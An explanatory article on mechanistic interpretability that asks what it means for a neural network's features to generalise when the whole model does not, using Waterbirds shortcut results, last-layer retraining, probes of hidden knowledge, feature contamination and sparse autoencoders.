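# Features, concepts and whole-model behaviour: what it means for a feature to generalise when the model does not

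## What features, concepts and whole-model behaviour are

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Researchers examine and alter a network's internals, and they mostly describe what they find in terms of features. A network that sorts photographs, for example, might have one feature for fur and another for wheels. Researchers often then ask whether a feature generalises, meaning it still works on data unlike the data the network learned from. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to predict or monitor a network in conditions nobody has tested, but it depends on what "feature" means, and the word has at least five meanings in current use.

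### A classifier that recognises the bird and answers from the background

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds image collection in 2019 by combining photographs of birds with photographs of landscapes. A classifier has to sort the birds into waterbirds and landbirds. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) reports that about 95% of the training birds of each type have a matching background, water behind waterbirds and land behind landbirds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against the wrong background, so a network that relies on the background makes few errors on the training images.

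Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained the same type of image network on several versions of this collection. They tested each network on ordinary composites and on birds against a plain grey background. The figures below are worst-group accuracies, meaning the network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst.

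| Training images | Tested on composites | Tested on grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

In the third row, the network scores 38.4% on the worst group. Guessing would score 50%, so in that group the network usually follows the background rather than the bird. When the background is removed, the same network, with the same weights, classifies the birds almost as well as a network that never saw a misleading background, so it had already learned to tell the birds apart. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that such networks learn both the bird and the background, and that the final layer can give the background too much weight.

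The network in the last row trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned a shortcut from landscapes, yet it also drops to 75.2% on composites. Some of the gap between the two test columns may therefore come from clutter. The fall down the composite column from 91.9% to 38.4% is cleaner evidence for the shortcut, because those rows differ in how often the backgrounds match. It also helped that the networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may already have been able to recognise birds to some extent, although Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other datasets without this earlier training.

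So something in this network keeps working while the network as a whole gives wrong answers. Saying what that something is takes some vocabulary.

### Activations, directions and ways to change them

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, called the activation at that layer for the given network input. Each position in the list is a neuron. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the computation as $a^{(0)} = x$ and $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, where $x$ is the network's input, $f^{(l)}$ is layer $l$, and the last layer's activation is the network's output.

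The list can also serve as coordinates, so that an activation of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions. The projection $\phi^{\top}h(x)$ is a single number for each input that measures how far the activation $h(x)$ extends along a direction $\phi$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, that if a network represents something along a direction, this number approximately measures how strongly it is present.

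Researchers often find such directions with a probe, a small classifier they train on activations to predict a property they choose, such as whether a word is a noun. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions without being given a property to predict. It approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of these directions. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. The section on directions discusses how well this approximation works.

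A successful probe shows that information can be extracted from a network's internal states, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to intervene by changing an internal state, letting the rest of the computation run, and looking at the output. Ablation removes the state, for instance by setting it to zero. Steering strengthens or weakens it, for instance by adding a multiple of a direction to the activation. The readout is the later part of the network, which turns internal states into an output. In the bird classifier, the readout is the final layer, which gives the background too much weight.

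### Five things that papers call a feature

Joshi and colleagues list four objects inside a network that interpretability papers call features, and other authors use the word for something outside it. That makes five:

- A neuron. Early work treated single neurons as the natural unit, until it became clear that many of them respond to several unrelated things.
- A direction in activation space, or a subspace, which is what several directions span together. Joshi and colleagues themselves call any subspace a feature and leave open whether it means anything.
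- An SAE latent.
- A node in a circuit, where a circuit is a portion of the network's computation whose parts jointly produce some behaviour.
- A property of the input. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) a feature is a property of the input that people can interpret and that the activations encode. The word "dog", for example, may lead a language model to encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

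Research on misleading training data also uses "feature" in the input sense, to mean a part of the input that exists independently of any neural network. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), for example, a core feature is reliably related to the right answer, while a spurious feature is one whose relationship to the answer may not hold on new data. The bird is a core feature and the landscape is a spurious one.

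In *'Feature' is overloaded terminology*, Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at DeepMind, objects to calling the entries in an SAE's dictionary "features". Calling them that assumes the SAE has found something the network itself uses, which still has to be shown. He sensibly prefers "latent". The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) is a fair illustration of what can go wrong when people treat a latent and its label as the same thing.

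The definition of a feature has also shifted. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, called the notion "central yet elusive" and took features to be the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be split into simpler factors. Barez and colleagues drop indivisibility and define a feature in relation to a concept, which is a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. The feature is a geometric structure in activation space that is causally relevant to the concept and whose activation predicts the concept's presence or expression. A probe can test the prediction, but testing causal relevance requires an intervention, and a structure can pass one test and fail the other.

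Under this definition, a feature need not be the model's only representation of a concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal in language models. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may also encode refusal in other layers and in other shapes. If the known direction stops working on new data, the model may therefore still represent refusal. The definition also doesn't specify which inputs the prediction has to hold for. A direction may satisfy both conditions on the data where researchers found it and neither on new data. Whether it was ever "the refusal feature" then depends partly on how we define that term.

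### Vehicle and content

In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams complained that the field's founding papers place features both inside the network and in the things it recognises. In a 2020 paper on circuits, Chris Olah and colleagues describe early layers that "contain features like edge or curve detectors". They also describe neurons for recognising "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of the dog.

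Philosophers of mind commonly distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal thing that carries the information, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is the object or property in the world that it stands for. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the two raise separate research questions. One is which contents a model represents, for example whether a language model represents facts about the world or only facts about how words go together. The other is which vehicles carry those contents. A further question is why a vehicle has one content rather than another, and philosophers have several competing theories about this.

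Williams asks in passing whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things. Suppose every dog in a classifier's training photographs is fluffy, and nothing else in them is. The classifier has a direction that is strong for the dogs and weak for everything else, so researchers name it "the dog feature". They then show the classifier sheep and hairless dogs, and the direction is strong for the sheep and weak for the hairless dogs.

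Whether the dog feature generalised depends on what "feature" means. If it means the vehicle, the feature can be said to have generalised, since the direction still responds to fluff exactly as before and may still push the output towards "dog" exactly as before. If it means a vehicle with the content *dog*, the feature did not generalise. If it means the property in the world, it can again be said to have generalised, because being a dog still goes perfectly with the right label, whatever the network does. People who use the word in these three ways agree on every measurement. Nobody could have told from the training photographs whether the content was *dog* or *fluffy thing*, because the two always occurred together there.

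### One number per image, one number per dataset

People can also misunderstand each other by confusing what is defined for each input with what is defined over a set of inputs. A feature inside a network has one strength for each input, such as an image. A behaviour is also defined input by input, since it is what the model does with each one. Barez and colleagues treat it as a collection of pairs, the input $x$ and the output $f(x)$. Accuracy is an average over a set of inputs, so it depends on both the model and the set, and it can change when only the set does.

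*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) includes figures for another Waterbirds model that show the difference. On 1,000 test images, the model was right about 98% of the time in the two groups with matching backgrounds, and 70.5% and 77.0% of the time in the two mismatched groups. Its overall accuracy was 84.7%. With the same weights and group accuracies, its overall accuracy would have been between 96% and 97% if 95% of the test images had matching backgrounds, as in the training set, and at most 77% if none did.

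The same test included a run with the background masked out, and overall accuracy barely moved, from 84.7% to 84.1%. It would be easy to conclude that the background hardly matters to this model. In fact accuracy fell by about nine points in each matched group and rose by seven or eight in each mismatched one, and the changes nearly cancelled. (The masks came from the model's own selection of image segments, so the separation of bird from background is only approximate.)

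Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure reliance on a background one image at a time. Let $z_c(x)$ be the score a classifier gives to its predicted class $c$ on image $x$, and let $x^{\setminus q}$ be the same image without a cue $q$, such as the water. The effect of the cue is

$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q}).$$

A positive value means that the cue supported the prediction. Removing the cue need not change the predicted class, so a background could influence the prediction for every image in a test set without changing accuracy. Wang and Lu keep only the image-cue pairs whose effect exceeds a threshold, so their later results describe images on which the cue matters and give no estimate of how common such images are.

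The same distinction applies to interventions on internal states. Joshi and colleagues note that ablation experiments usually support claims about averages, such as the mean change in a model's output over a set of prompts. A claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt is stronger and needs stronger evidence.

### Generalisation within and outside the training distribution

A distribution, in this context, is a source of examples that makes some kinds of input common and others rare. A model generalises within its training distribution if it does well on new examples from the source that supplied its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation concerns examples from a different source. In the notation of *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, the quantity of interest is the expected loss

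$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu^{\text{test}}}\left[\ell(y, f_w(x))\right], \qquad \mu^{\text{train}} \neq \mu^{\text{test}},$$

where $f_w$ is the model with weights $w$, $y$ is the right answer, $\ell$ is a penalty for getting it wrong, and the two $\mu$s are the distributions behind the training and test data.

The inequality covers very different situations. If 95% of the training backgrounds match, the network has seen a few birds in the wrong place, and these are just more common in the test set. But it has never seen a waterbird on land if all the training backgrounds match. None of the networks trained on landscapes had seen the grey images, yet they did better on them, so out-of-distribution data can also be easier.

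The formula fits a whole model, because a model has outputs and the outputs have right answers to go with them. It has no place for an internal state. Anyone who says that a feature generalised has to supply what is missing: which object they are following from the old data to the new, and what would count as its working there. Researchers give four main answers to the question of what the unit is:

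- The unit is a direction in the network's activations, with a strength for every input.
- The unit is a concept, a content that a system can use in many combinations.
- The unit is a causal variable, an internal quantity with a definite effect on the output when somebody changes it.
- The unit is a behaviour of the whole model, the pattern in what it does from one input to the next.

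## How a feature can generalise when the model does not

The claim that any of these units "still works" on new data can mean three things. The unit may still indicate what it used to indicate, it may still push the output the way it used to, or it may only contain enough information for someone else to get the right answer from it. Each of these can be true while the model's own answers are wrong.

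### Three tests and the model's accuracy

Let $h(x)$ be the internal state for input $x$, and let $P$ be the distribution the inputs come from.

The tracking test compares the state with a property of the input, $v(x)$. The researcher fixes a rule $t$ for reading the property from the state, such as "the strength along this direction is above 2", and measures how often the rule is right:

$$T(P) = \Pr_{x\sim P}\left[t(h(x)) = v(x)\right]$$

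The state passes if $T$ is about as high on new data as on the training data, using the same rule for both. The formula for $T$ doesn't include the model's output.

The effect test compares the output with and without an intervention. If $o(x)$ is some numerical output, such as the score for "waterbird", and $h'$ is the altered state, then the average effect is

$$E(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[o(x;\, h \leftarrow h') - o(x)\right]$$

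The state passes if the effect on new data is the same as before. There are no right answers in this formula, so a state that reliably pushes the model towards a wrong answer passes too. Averages can also hide changes that cancel, as they did with the masked backgrounds. (The section on causal variables covers interchange interventions, which set a state to the value it has on some other input.)

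For the readout test, the researcher discards the later part of the model and fits a replacement $\hat g$, usually a linear classifier, on a sample of the new data. The score comes from a separate sample:

$$R(P) = \Pr_{x\sim P}\left[\hat g(h(x)) = y(x)\right]$$

Here $y(x)$ is the right answer. The model's accuracy, $A(P) = \Pr_{x\sim P}[f(x) = y(x)]$, is similar to $R$ but uses the model's own readout. A high $R$ with a low $A$ means the information was present in a usable form, but the rest of the model used it poorly.

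### Two detectors and one readout

Suppose a bird classifier has two internal detectors, each of which outputs +1 for "waterbird" or −1 for "landbird". Detector $c$ responds to the bird and is right 90% of the time on any data. Detector $s$ responds to the background. It never confuses water with land, but the background matches the bird in 95% of training images and only 50% of new ones. The two types of bird are equally common, and the detectors' errors are independent given the type of bird.

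The best readout for the training data follows from the odds. A vote for "waterbird" from $c$ multiplies the odds of a waterbird by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a vote from $s$ multiplies them by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted sum:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{waterbird})}{\Pr(\text{landbird})} = 2.20\,c + 2.94\,s$$

Since 2.94 is larger than 2.20, $s$ wins every disagreement, and the model always answers as $s$ alone would.

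| Measurement | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking: $c$ matches the bird | 90% | 90% |
| Tracking: $s$ matches the bird | 95% | 50% |
| Tracking: $s$ matches the background | 100% | 100% |
| Effect of flipping $c$ on the log-odds | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Decisions that change when $c$ flips | 0% | 0% |
| Newly fitted readout from $c$ and $s$ | 95% | 90% |
| Model's accuracy | 95% | 50% |

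Detector $c$ passes the tracking test. It also passes the effect test, since flipping it moves the log-odds by twice 2.20 on every input in both datasets. But the flip never changes the decision. When $s$ favours a waterbird, flipping $c$ lowers the model's probability of a waterbird from 99.4% to 67.9%, which is still above half. An experimenter who recorded only decisions would conclude that $c$ does nothing, while one who recorded log-odds would conclude that it matters a good deal. Either result would carry over to the new data.

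A readout fitted on new data gives $c$ its old weight of 2.20 and $s$ a weight of zero, which raises accuracy to 90%. Nothing was wrong with $c$, or with $s$ if its content is the background. The feature $s$ fails the tracking test only if we take it to represent the bird.

The failure is also very sensitive to the training data. If the background had matched in 89% of training images, the detectors would have been exactly the same, but the weight on $s$ would have been 2.09. The model would then have followed $c$ whenever $c$ and $s$ disagreed, and it would have scored 90% on both datasets.

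Real networks are messier than this example, but at least one adds up its evidence in a similar way. Kirichenko and colleagues showed a Waterbirds network each bird on a plain grey background, each landscape without a bird, and the two combined. The output scores for the combined image were close to the sum of the scores for its two parts. Scores in a real network are graded, so a clear bird can outweigh a faint background. This is presumably why their network trained only on images whose backgrounds matched the birds still got 38.4% of its worst group right, while the network in the example would get none right.

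### Refitting the last layer

In the best-known use of the readout test, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way on data with a misleading cue, froze everything except the final layer, and fitted a new final layer on a small held-out set in which every group was equally common. They used two image datasets and two text datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither, and in CivilComments it is to recognise toxic comments.

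| Dataset | Misleading cue | Worst group before | Worst group after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The mean columns weight each group by its share of the training data, and they fall in every row. We would expect this from the two-detector example, where refitting lowers the readout's score on the training data from 95% to 90% because the readout no longer uses a cue that helps on such data.

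Refitting only the final layer did about as well as Group DRO, which trains the whole network and uses group labels to give extra weight to the groups on which the network performs badly. Group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 88.9% in CelebA.

The frozen part of the network doesn't need to have seen any exceptions to the misleading pattern. In another run, the researchers removed all the mismatched groups from the training data, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 31.9%. Refitting the final layer on balanced data brought it up to 89.9%. On CelebA, the same procedure raised it from 21.7% to 89.0%.

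They also trained a small network from scratch on handwritten digits grouped into five classes, each paired with a colour. When the colour always matched the class in training, refitting raised the network's worst-group accuracy on randomly coloured digits from 0% to 77.3%. When the colour matched 80% of the time, refitting raised it from 85.1% to 93.8%. A perfectly reliable shortcut therefore seems to leave the network with a poorer representation of the digits, but it harms the representation much less than it harms the answers.

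### Whether the new readout learns the task itself

One objection is that the new readout may learn the task during the refit, since the researcher fits it on labelled examples, and that the frozen network may contribute little. The refitting set for Waterbirds had about 500 images, and each activation had 2,048 numbers. A linear readout with that many weights can fit practically any labelling of 500 points, including a random one. Its accuracy on the refitting set therefore can't answer the objection, so researchers need to measure its accuracy on other images.

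One standard check is a control task: fit the same kind of readout to labels the network had no reason to encode, such as random ones, and see how well it does. If it does nearly as well as on the real labels, the credit belongs to the readout. The small refitting set is also part of the usual reply, since 500 images don't seem like enough to learn about birds from. Kirichenko and colleagues ran several comparisons that serve the same purpose. In each one, balanced held-out data trains some or all of a network:

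| What the balanced data trained | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer of a network already trained on the task | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Final layer of an ImageNet network that never trained on the task | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| All of an ImageNet network that never trained on the task | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| All of a network from scratch | 35.6% | 77.8% |

On Waterbirds, the bottom row answers the simple form of the objection, because the balanced data can't teach a network to recognise birds from pixels. Much of the 92.9% must therefore come from information already in the activations. But the second row shows that almost all of that information was there before the network saw any Waterbirds images. So the refit is good evidence that the activations encode the type of bird, and rather weak evidence that training on misleading data taught the network about birds.

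The objection is stronger for CelebA. A fresh network reaches 77.8% with balanced data alone, so a good part of the refitted network's 88.3% may come from the refitting data. The original training still adds about ten points.

An experiment on composite pictures shows why a baseline is needed. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object (another digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle) in the bottom half. The researchers trained a network on the top digits only, then refitted its final layer to classify the bottom halves. It reached 92.5% on digits and 92.1% on clothing, but only 61.4% on vehicles. A new readout can therefore score 92% on something that the network's original training did not require it to learn.

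They then compared these scores with those of readouts from networks trained on the whole pictures. When the top digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, the readouts beat the baseline on all three types of picture. When it always matched, the digit readout still beat the baseline, by 99% to 92%, but the clothing and vehicle readouts did not. In those two cases, the refit gives no evidence that the network learned the harder object. The 77.3% for coloured digits should probably be discounted somewhat for the same reason.

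So the objection is partly right, and a readout score means little without a comparison to a network that lacks the relevant training. But the objection doesn't refute the general claim, because on the composite pictures with an imperfect shortcut, the network had learned a second cue well, regardless of its own answers.

### Earlier layers

A readout test examines one layer, usually the last before the output, and using that layer has limits. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the last layer of a network that tends to classify images by texture, so that it labels a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. On images where shape and texture conflict, the network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new final layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas a network trained from scratch on such images classified by shape 81.4% of the time.

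Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, fitted linear readouts at every layer of publicly available networks and compared the best earlier layer with the last. When they fitted on plenty of out-of-distribution data, the best earlier layer of a ResNet, a common type of image network, beat the last layer by 16.8 points on a version of the coloured digits. It led by 6.3 points on CIFAR-10C, a set of small photographs with added noise and blur, and by 1.6 points on a version of that set with more classes. For vision transformers, a newer design, the gains on the same three datasets were 1.1, 1.3 and −0.2 points. On Waterbirds with plenty of data, the last two layers scored almost the same, at 94.0% and 93.9%.

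The gaps were much larger when they fitted the readouts on the original training data only:

| Dataset | Last layer, worst group | Best earlier layer, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| CelebA with several misleading cues | 20.8% | 46.0% |

They used held-out data from the new distribution to pick the layer, so these gains require some of that data, and the best of several layers has an advantage over a single one. Still, 26 points on CelebA is a large gain from choosing a layer.

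This result is also relevant to the objection about refitting, because a readout fitted on the old training data can't have picked up the new distribution's statistics. In the two-detector example, refitting on the old data would give the same weights, 2.20 and 2.94, and score 50%. If a readout from an earlier layer does better, that layer must provide it with something different.

Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layer is over-specialised to the training data, possibly because the network has memorised the few mismatched examples. For each group of images they compared the average distance between training and test activations with the average distance among the training activations themselves. At earlier layers the two were close. At the last layer, test images from the rare groups lay noticeably further away. On this account the network's last layer puts a training photograph of a blond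 man in the right place because of that particular photograph, and puts a new blond man somewhere else. The same property would then pass a tracking test at one layer and fail it at the next. (A later section takes up networks that contain separate circuits for memorising and for generalising.)

The distances are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. They do show that the claim "the network represents hair colour robustly" is incomplete unless it specifies which layer.

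### Vision-language models that answer without using what the encoder gives them

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model, and the boundary between them is a natural place to run a readout test. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared several open-source models with a direct readout of their image encoders. The tasks included judging depth and matching points between pictures, for example by choosing which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point, where chance is 25%. The full models did much worse than their encoders and fell to near chance.

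Fu and colleagues probed the visual information at every layer of the language model and got accuracy similar to the encoder's, so the information mostly survived. Tuning the prompt helped somewhat but left most of the gap. The models' multiple-choice answers resembled those of a baseline given no image. Fu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret the visual representations.

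This closely resembles the two-detector example, with the language model's habits in the role of $s$, but there are two differences. The failing part here is a whole language model, so no simple reweighting would fix it. The language model may also never have learned a good readout for these tasks, in which case there was no working behaviour on the training data to lose.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) examines attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input contributes to later computation. In the deeper layers, attention often concentrated on the region of the image containing the evidence, even when the model answered wrongly. Attention to a region doesn't prove that the model has extracted the right content from it. But when the researchers masked the image to highlight those regions, accuracy rose across four families of models. They did no training,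 so a new readout that had learned the task can't explain the improvement.

Behaviour alone can't show what causes such failures. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many vision-language models give the same answer to a classic visual illusion even after someone alters the picture so that the answer should change. The language model may be repeating a familiar answer despite receiving good visual information, or the visual information may be poor. The paper lists both among the likely causes.

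### Facts that a probe can find and the model doesn't state

Probes can similarly recover information from a language model's activations that does not appear in what the model writes. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that a model's internal states carry information about whether its output is true, which helps detect errors. But such a signal might only reflect the model's uncertainty, and it is easier to recognise that an answer is wrong than to know the right one.

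Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a stricter measure. For a question $q$ they collect correct answers $a$ and plausible wrong answers $\tilde a$, and score every answer with some function $S$. The model's knowledge according to $S$ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K_q = \frac{\left|\{(a,\tilde a) : S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\}\right|}{\left|\{(a,\tilde a)\}\right|}$$

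They compute this once with a linear probe on the model's activations and again with scores from the model's outputs, such as the probability of writing the answer. If the probe beats every output-based score they tried by a statistically significant margin, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The right answers are "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The two correct and four wrong candidates form eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's own probabilities ranked three of these pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly and put "Volvo Buses" first.

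On about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, the probe's average $K$ was higher than that of the best output-based score by a relative 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama 3. A smaller run on the larger Qwen3-32B showed a relative difference of 12.5%. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had failed to write it in 1,000 attempts.

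The controls here are better than in most refitting experiments. No person, book or company in the probe's training questions appeared in the test questions, so the probe couldn't have learned the answers during its own training. The positive training examples were also the model's first-choice answers. A probe that had only learned to favour likely answers would have ranked answers the model never wrote near the bottom.

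Whether an answer counts as "not stated" depends on which output one looks at. The best output-based score came from showing the model a candidate answer and measuring the probability that it says the answer is true. Llama's gap is small largely because it does well on this test, where it can confirm some answers that it fails to write.

The practical gain was modest too. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Sampling 1,000 answers and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer by hand whenever the model hadn't produced it raised accuracy to 32.0%.

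The experiment shows that a fact can be present in the activations, in linear form, and still hardly ever appear in the output. The probe also works on new people and companies, which is a kind of tracking test with truth as the property. But the questions are ordinary, so it would be a stretch to call the result out-of-distribution generalisation by the model.

### When the feature breaks as well

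In all of these cases the internal state is sound, but the rest of the model misuses it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature Contamination* that training often spoils the internal states themselves, and that this can happen without any misleading correlation.

Their theoretical model is a network with one hidden layer. Each input is a sum of core features $m_j$ and background features $m_j$, all at right angles to one another:

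$$x = \sum_{j\in\text{core}} y\,z_j\,m_j + \sum_{j\in\text{background}} z_j\,m_j$$

The label $y$ is +1 or −1 and sets the sign of the core part. The strengths $z_j$ lie between 0 and 1 in training and are independent of the label, so the background can't be used to predict it. On new data, the core part stays the same and the background strengths become negative.

The network learns the background as well as the core features because of the ReLU, the function that sets a neuron's output to zero whenever its input is negative. Early in training, each neuron comes to be active mainly for one class. A neuron learns only from inputs on which it is active, so it learns almost entirely from that class. Those inputs contain both background and core features, and every update adds a bit of both to the neuron's weights. Inputs from the other class contain the same background and would push the weights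 the other way, but the neuron is inactive on them, so they don't update its weights.

As a made-up example, suppose that for a typical input of the class it responds to, a neuron receives 1 from the core features and 0.8 from the background, for a total of 1.8. For the other class it receives −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, so it outputs 0 and separates the two classes. On new data the background contributes −0.8, and the same object now produces only 0.2. If the object's core features are slightly weaker than usual, the neuron outputs 0.

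A new final layer can change the weight on each neuron, but it can't separate what is summed inside the neuron. Zhang and colleagues prove that in this setting the training loss goes to nearly zero while the loss on new data stays substantial. The loss penalises weak correct answers as well as wrong ones, so the theorem isn't directly about error rates. They also prove that a network without the ReLU accumulates almost no background, because the updates from the two classes cancel.

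Their experiment on large networks is more worrying for anyone who identifies a feature by how it behaves on familiar data. They trained new networks to reproduce the activations of CLIP image encoders, which cope well with new kinds of images. The copies had the same design as the originals and did about as well on images from the training distribution, but they did much worse on new kinds of images. Across five test sets based on ImageNet, they closed only about half of the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the originals. The copies' activations matched the originals' on the training data, but the match didn't hold elsewhere.

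The link between this experiment and the theorem is suggestive at best. In the copies, individual neurons respond mostly to a few classes, as the theory requires, and they become less selective on new images. Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction show that the main object has less influence on the prediction, but other kinds of damage could produce the same patterns.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on very diverse data protects a network by making core and background features add up in a simple way, with less mixing inside neurons. That would reconcile their results with those of last-layer retraining, since the Waterbirds networks were first trained on ImageNet. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds from scratch, its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and refitting the final layer raised it only to 53.9%. They attribute this to the small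 size of the dataset, which is also a plausible explanation. On the far larger CelebA dataset, refitting the final layer of a network trained from scratch raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%, so pretraining on ImageNet isn't always necessary.

The two bodies of work also fitted their linear readouts on different data. Zhang and colleagues used images from the training distribution, whereas last-layer retraining uses data without the misleading pattern. A copy of CLIP that does badly with a readout fitted on the training distribution might do much better with one fitted on the new images. Fitting readouts on the new images for both the originals and the copies would show how much of the gap comes from lost information and how much from information that has moved to where the old readout can't use it.

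## The view that features are directions in a network's activations

A direction is the most concrete thing we could track from the old data to the new. It is a fixed list of numbers, so anyone with access to the activations can measure how strongly it is present, even for a photograph or sentence unlike anything in the training data, regardless of what they think the direction means.

The case for directions as the basic unit rests on two hypotheses. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, adopts both. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in their activation spaces. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can have many more of these directions than dimensions, because the directions only need to be almost at right angles to each other. If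 both are true, a method that recovers the directions would produce a list of the network's features, and we could measure whether each one generalises.

### How a network can store more properties than it has dimensions

A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions that are all at right angles to each other. Gemma 2 2B, a smaller version of Google's Gemma 2, has 2,304 numbers in each activation, so at most 2,304 properties could each have a direction at right angles to all the others. That seems far too few to cover everything such a model can write about.

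Far more directions fit in the same space if they can overlap slightly. Cosine similarity measures the overlap, and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in magnitude, which is 0.02 for Gemma.

The cost is interference. If property $j$ is present with strength $a_j$ along the direction $\phi_j$, then projecting the activation $h$ onto $\phi_i$ gives

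$$\phi_i^{\top}h = a_i + \sum_{j\neq i} a_j\,\phi_i^{\top}\phi_j$$

The first term is the strength we want and the second is noise from the other properties. If the directions are random and $k$ properties are present with strength 1, the noise is typically about $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 20 properties in 2,304 dimensions this is 0.09, so the reading is close to 1 for a property that is present and close to 0 for one that is absent. For 2,000 properties the noise is 0.93, which makes the reading nearly useless. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the many possible properties are present at once. This is plausible for language, since many properties, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, occur in very few sentences.

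The hypothesis also explains why single neurons are hard to interpret. If a network represents more properties than it has neurons, most neurons have to help represent several properties.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE tries to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. Its encoder computes a strength for every latent $i$ in the dictionary:

$$f_i(h) = \text{ReLU}(w_i^{\top}h + b_i)$$

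Here $w_i$ is the direction the latent reads and $b_i$ is a constant that sets its threshold. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions $d_i$ in proportion to these strengths, plus a constant $b$:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$$

Training minimises the average of

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(h)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the active latents, which pushes most of them to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

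A latent therefore has a reading direction $w_i$ and a writing direction $d_i$, which need not be the same. Whether a latent still tracks a property on new data depends on $w_i$ and $b_i$. Steering with a latent usually means adding $d_i$ to the activations.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token (a word or piece of a word). The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the SAEs did not capture up to 35% of it. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

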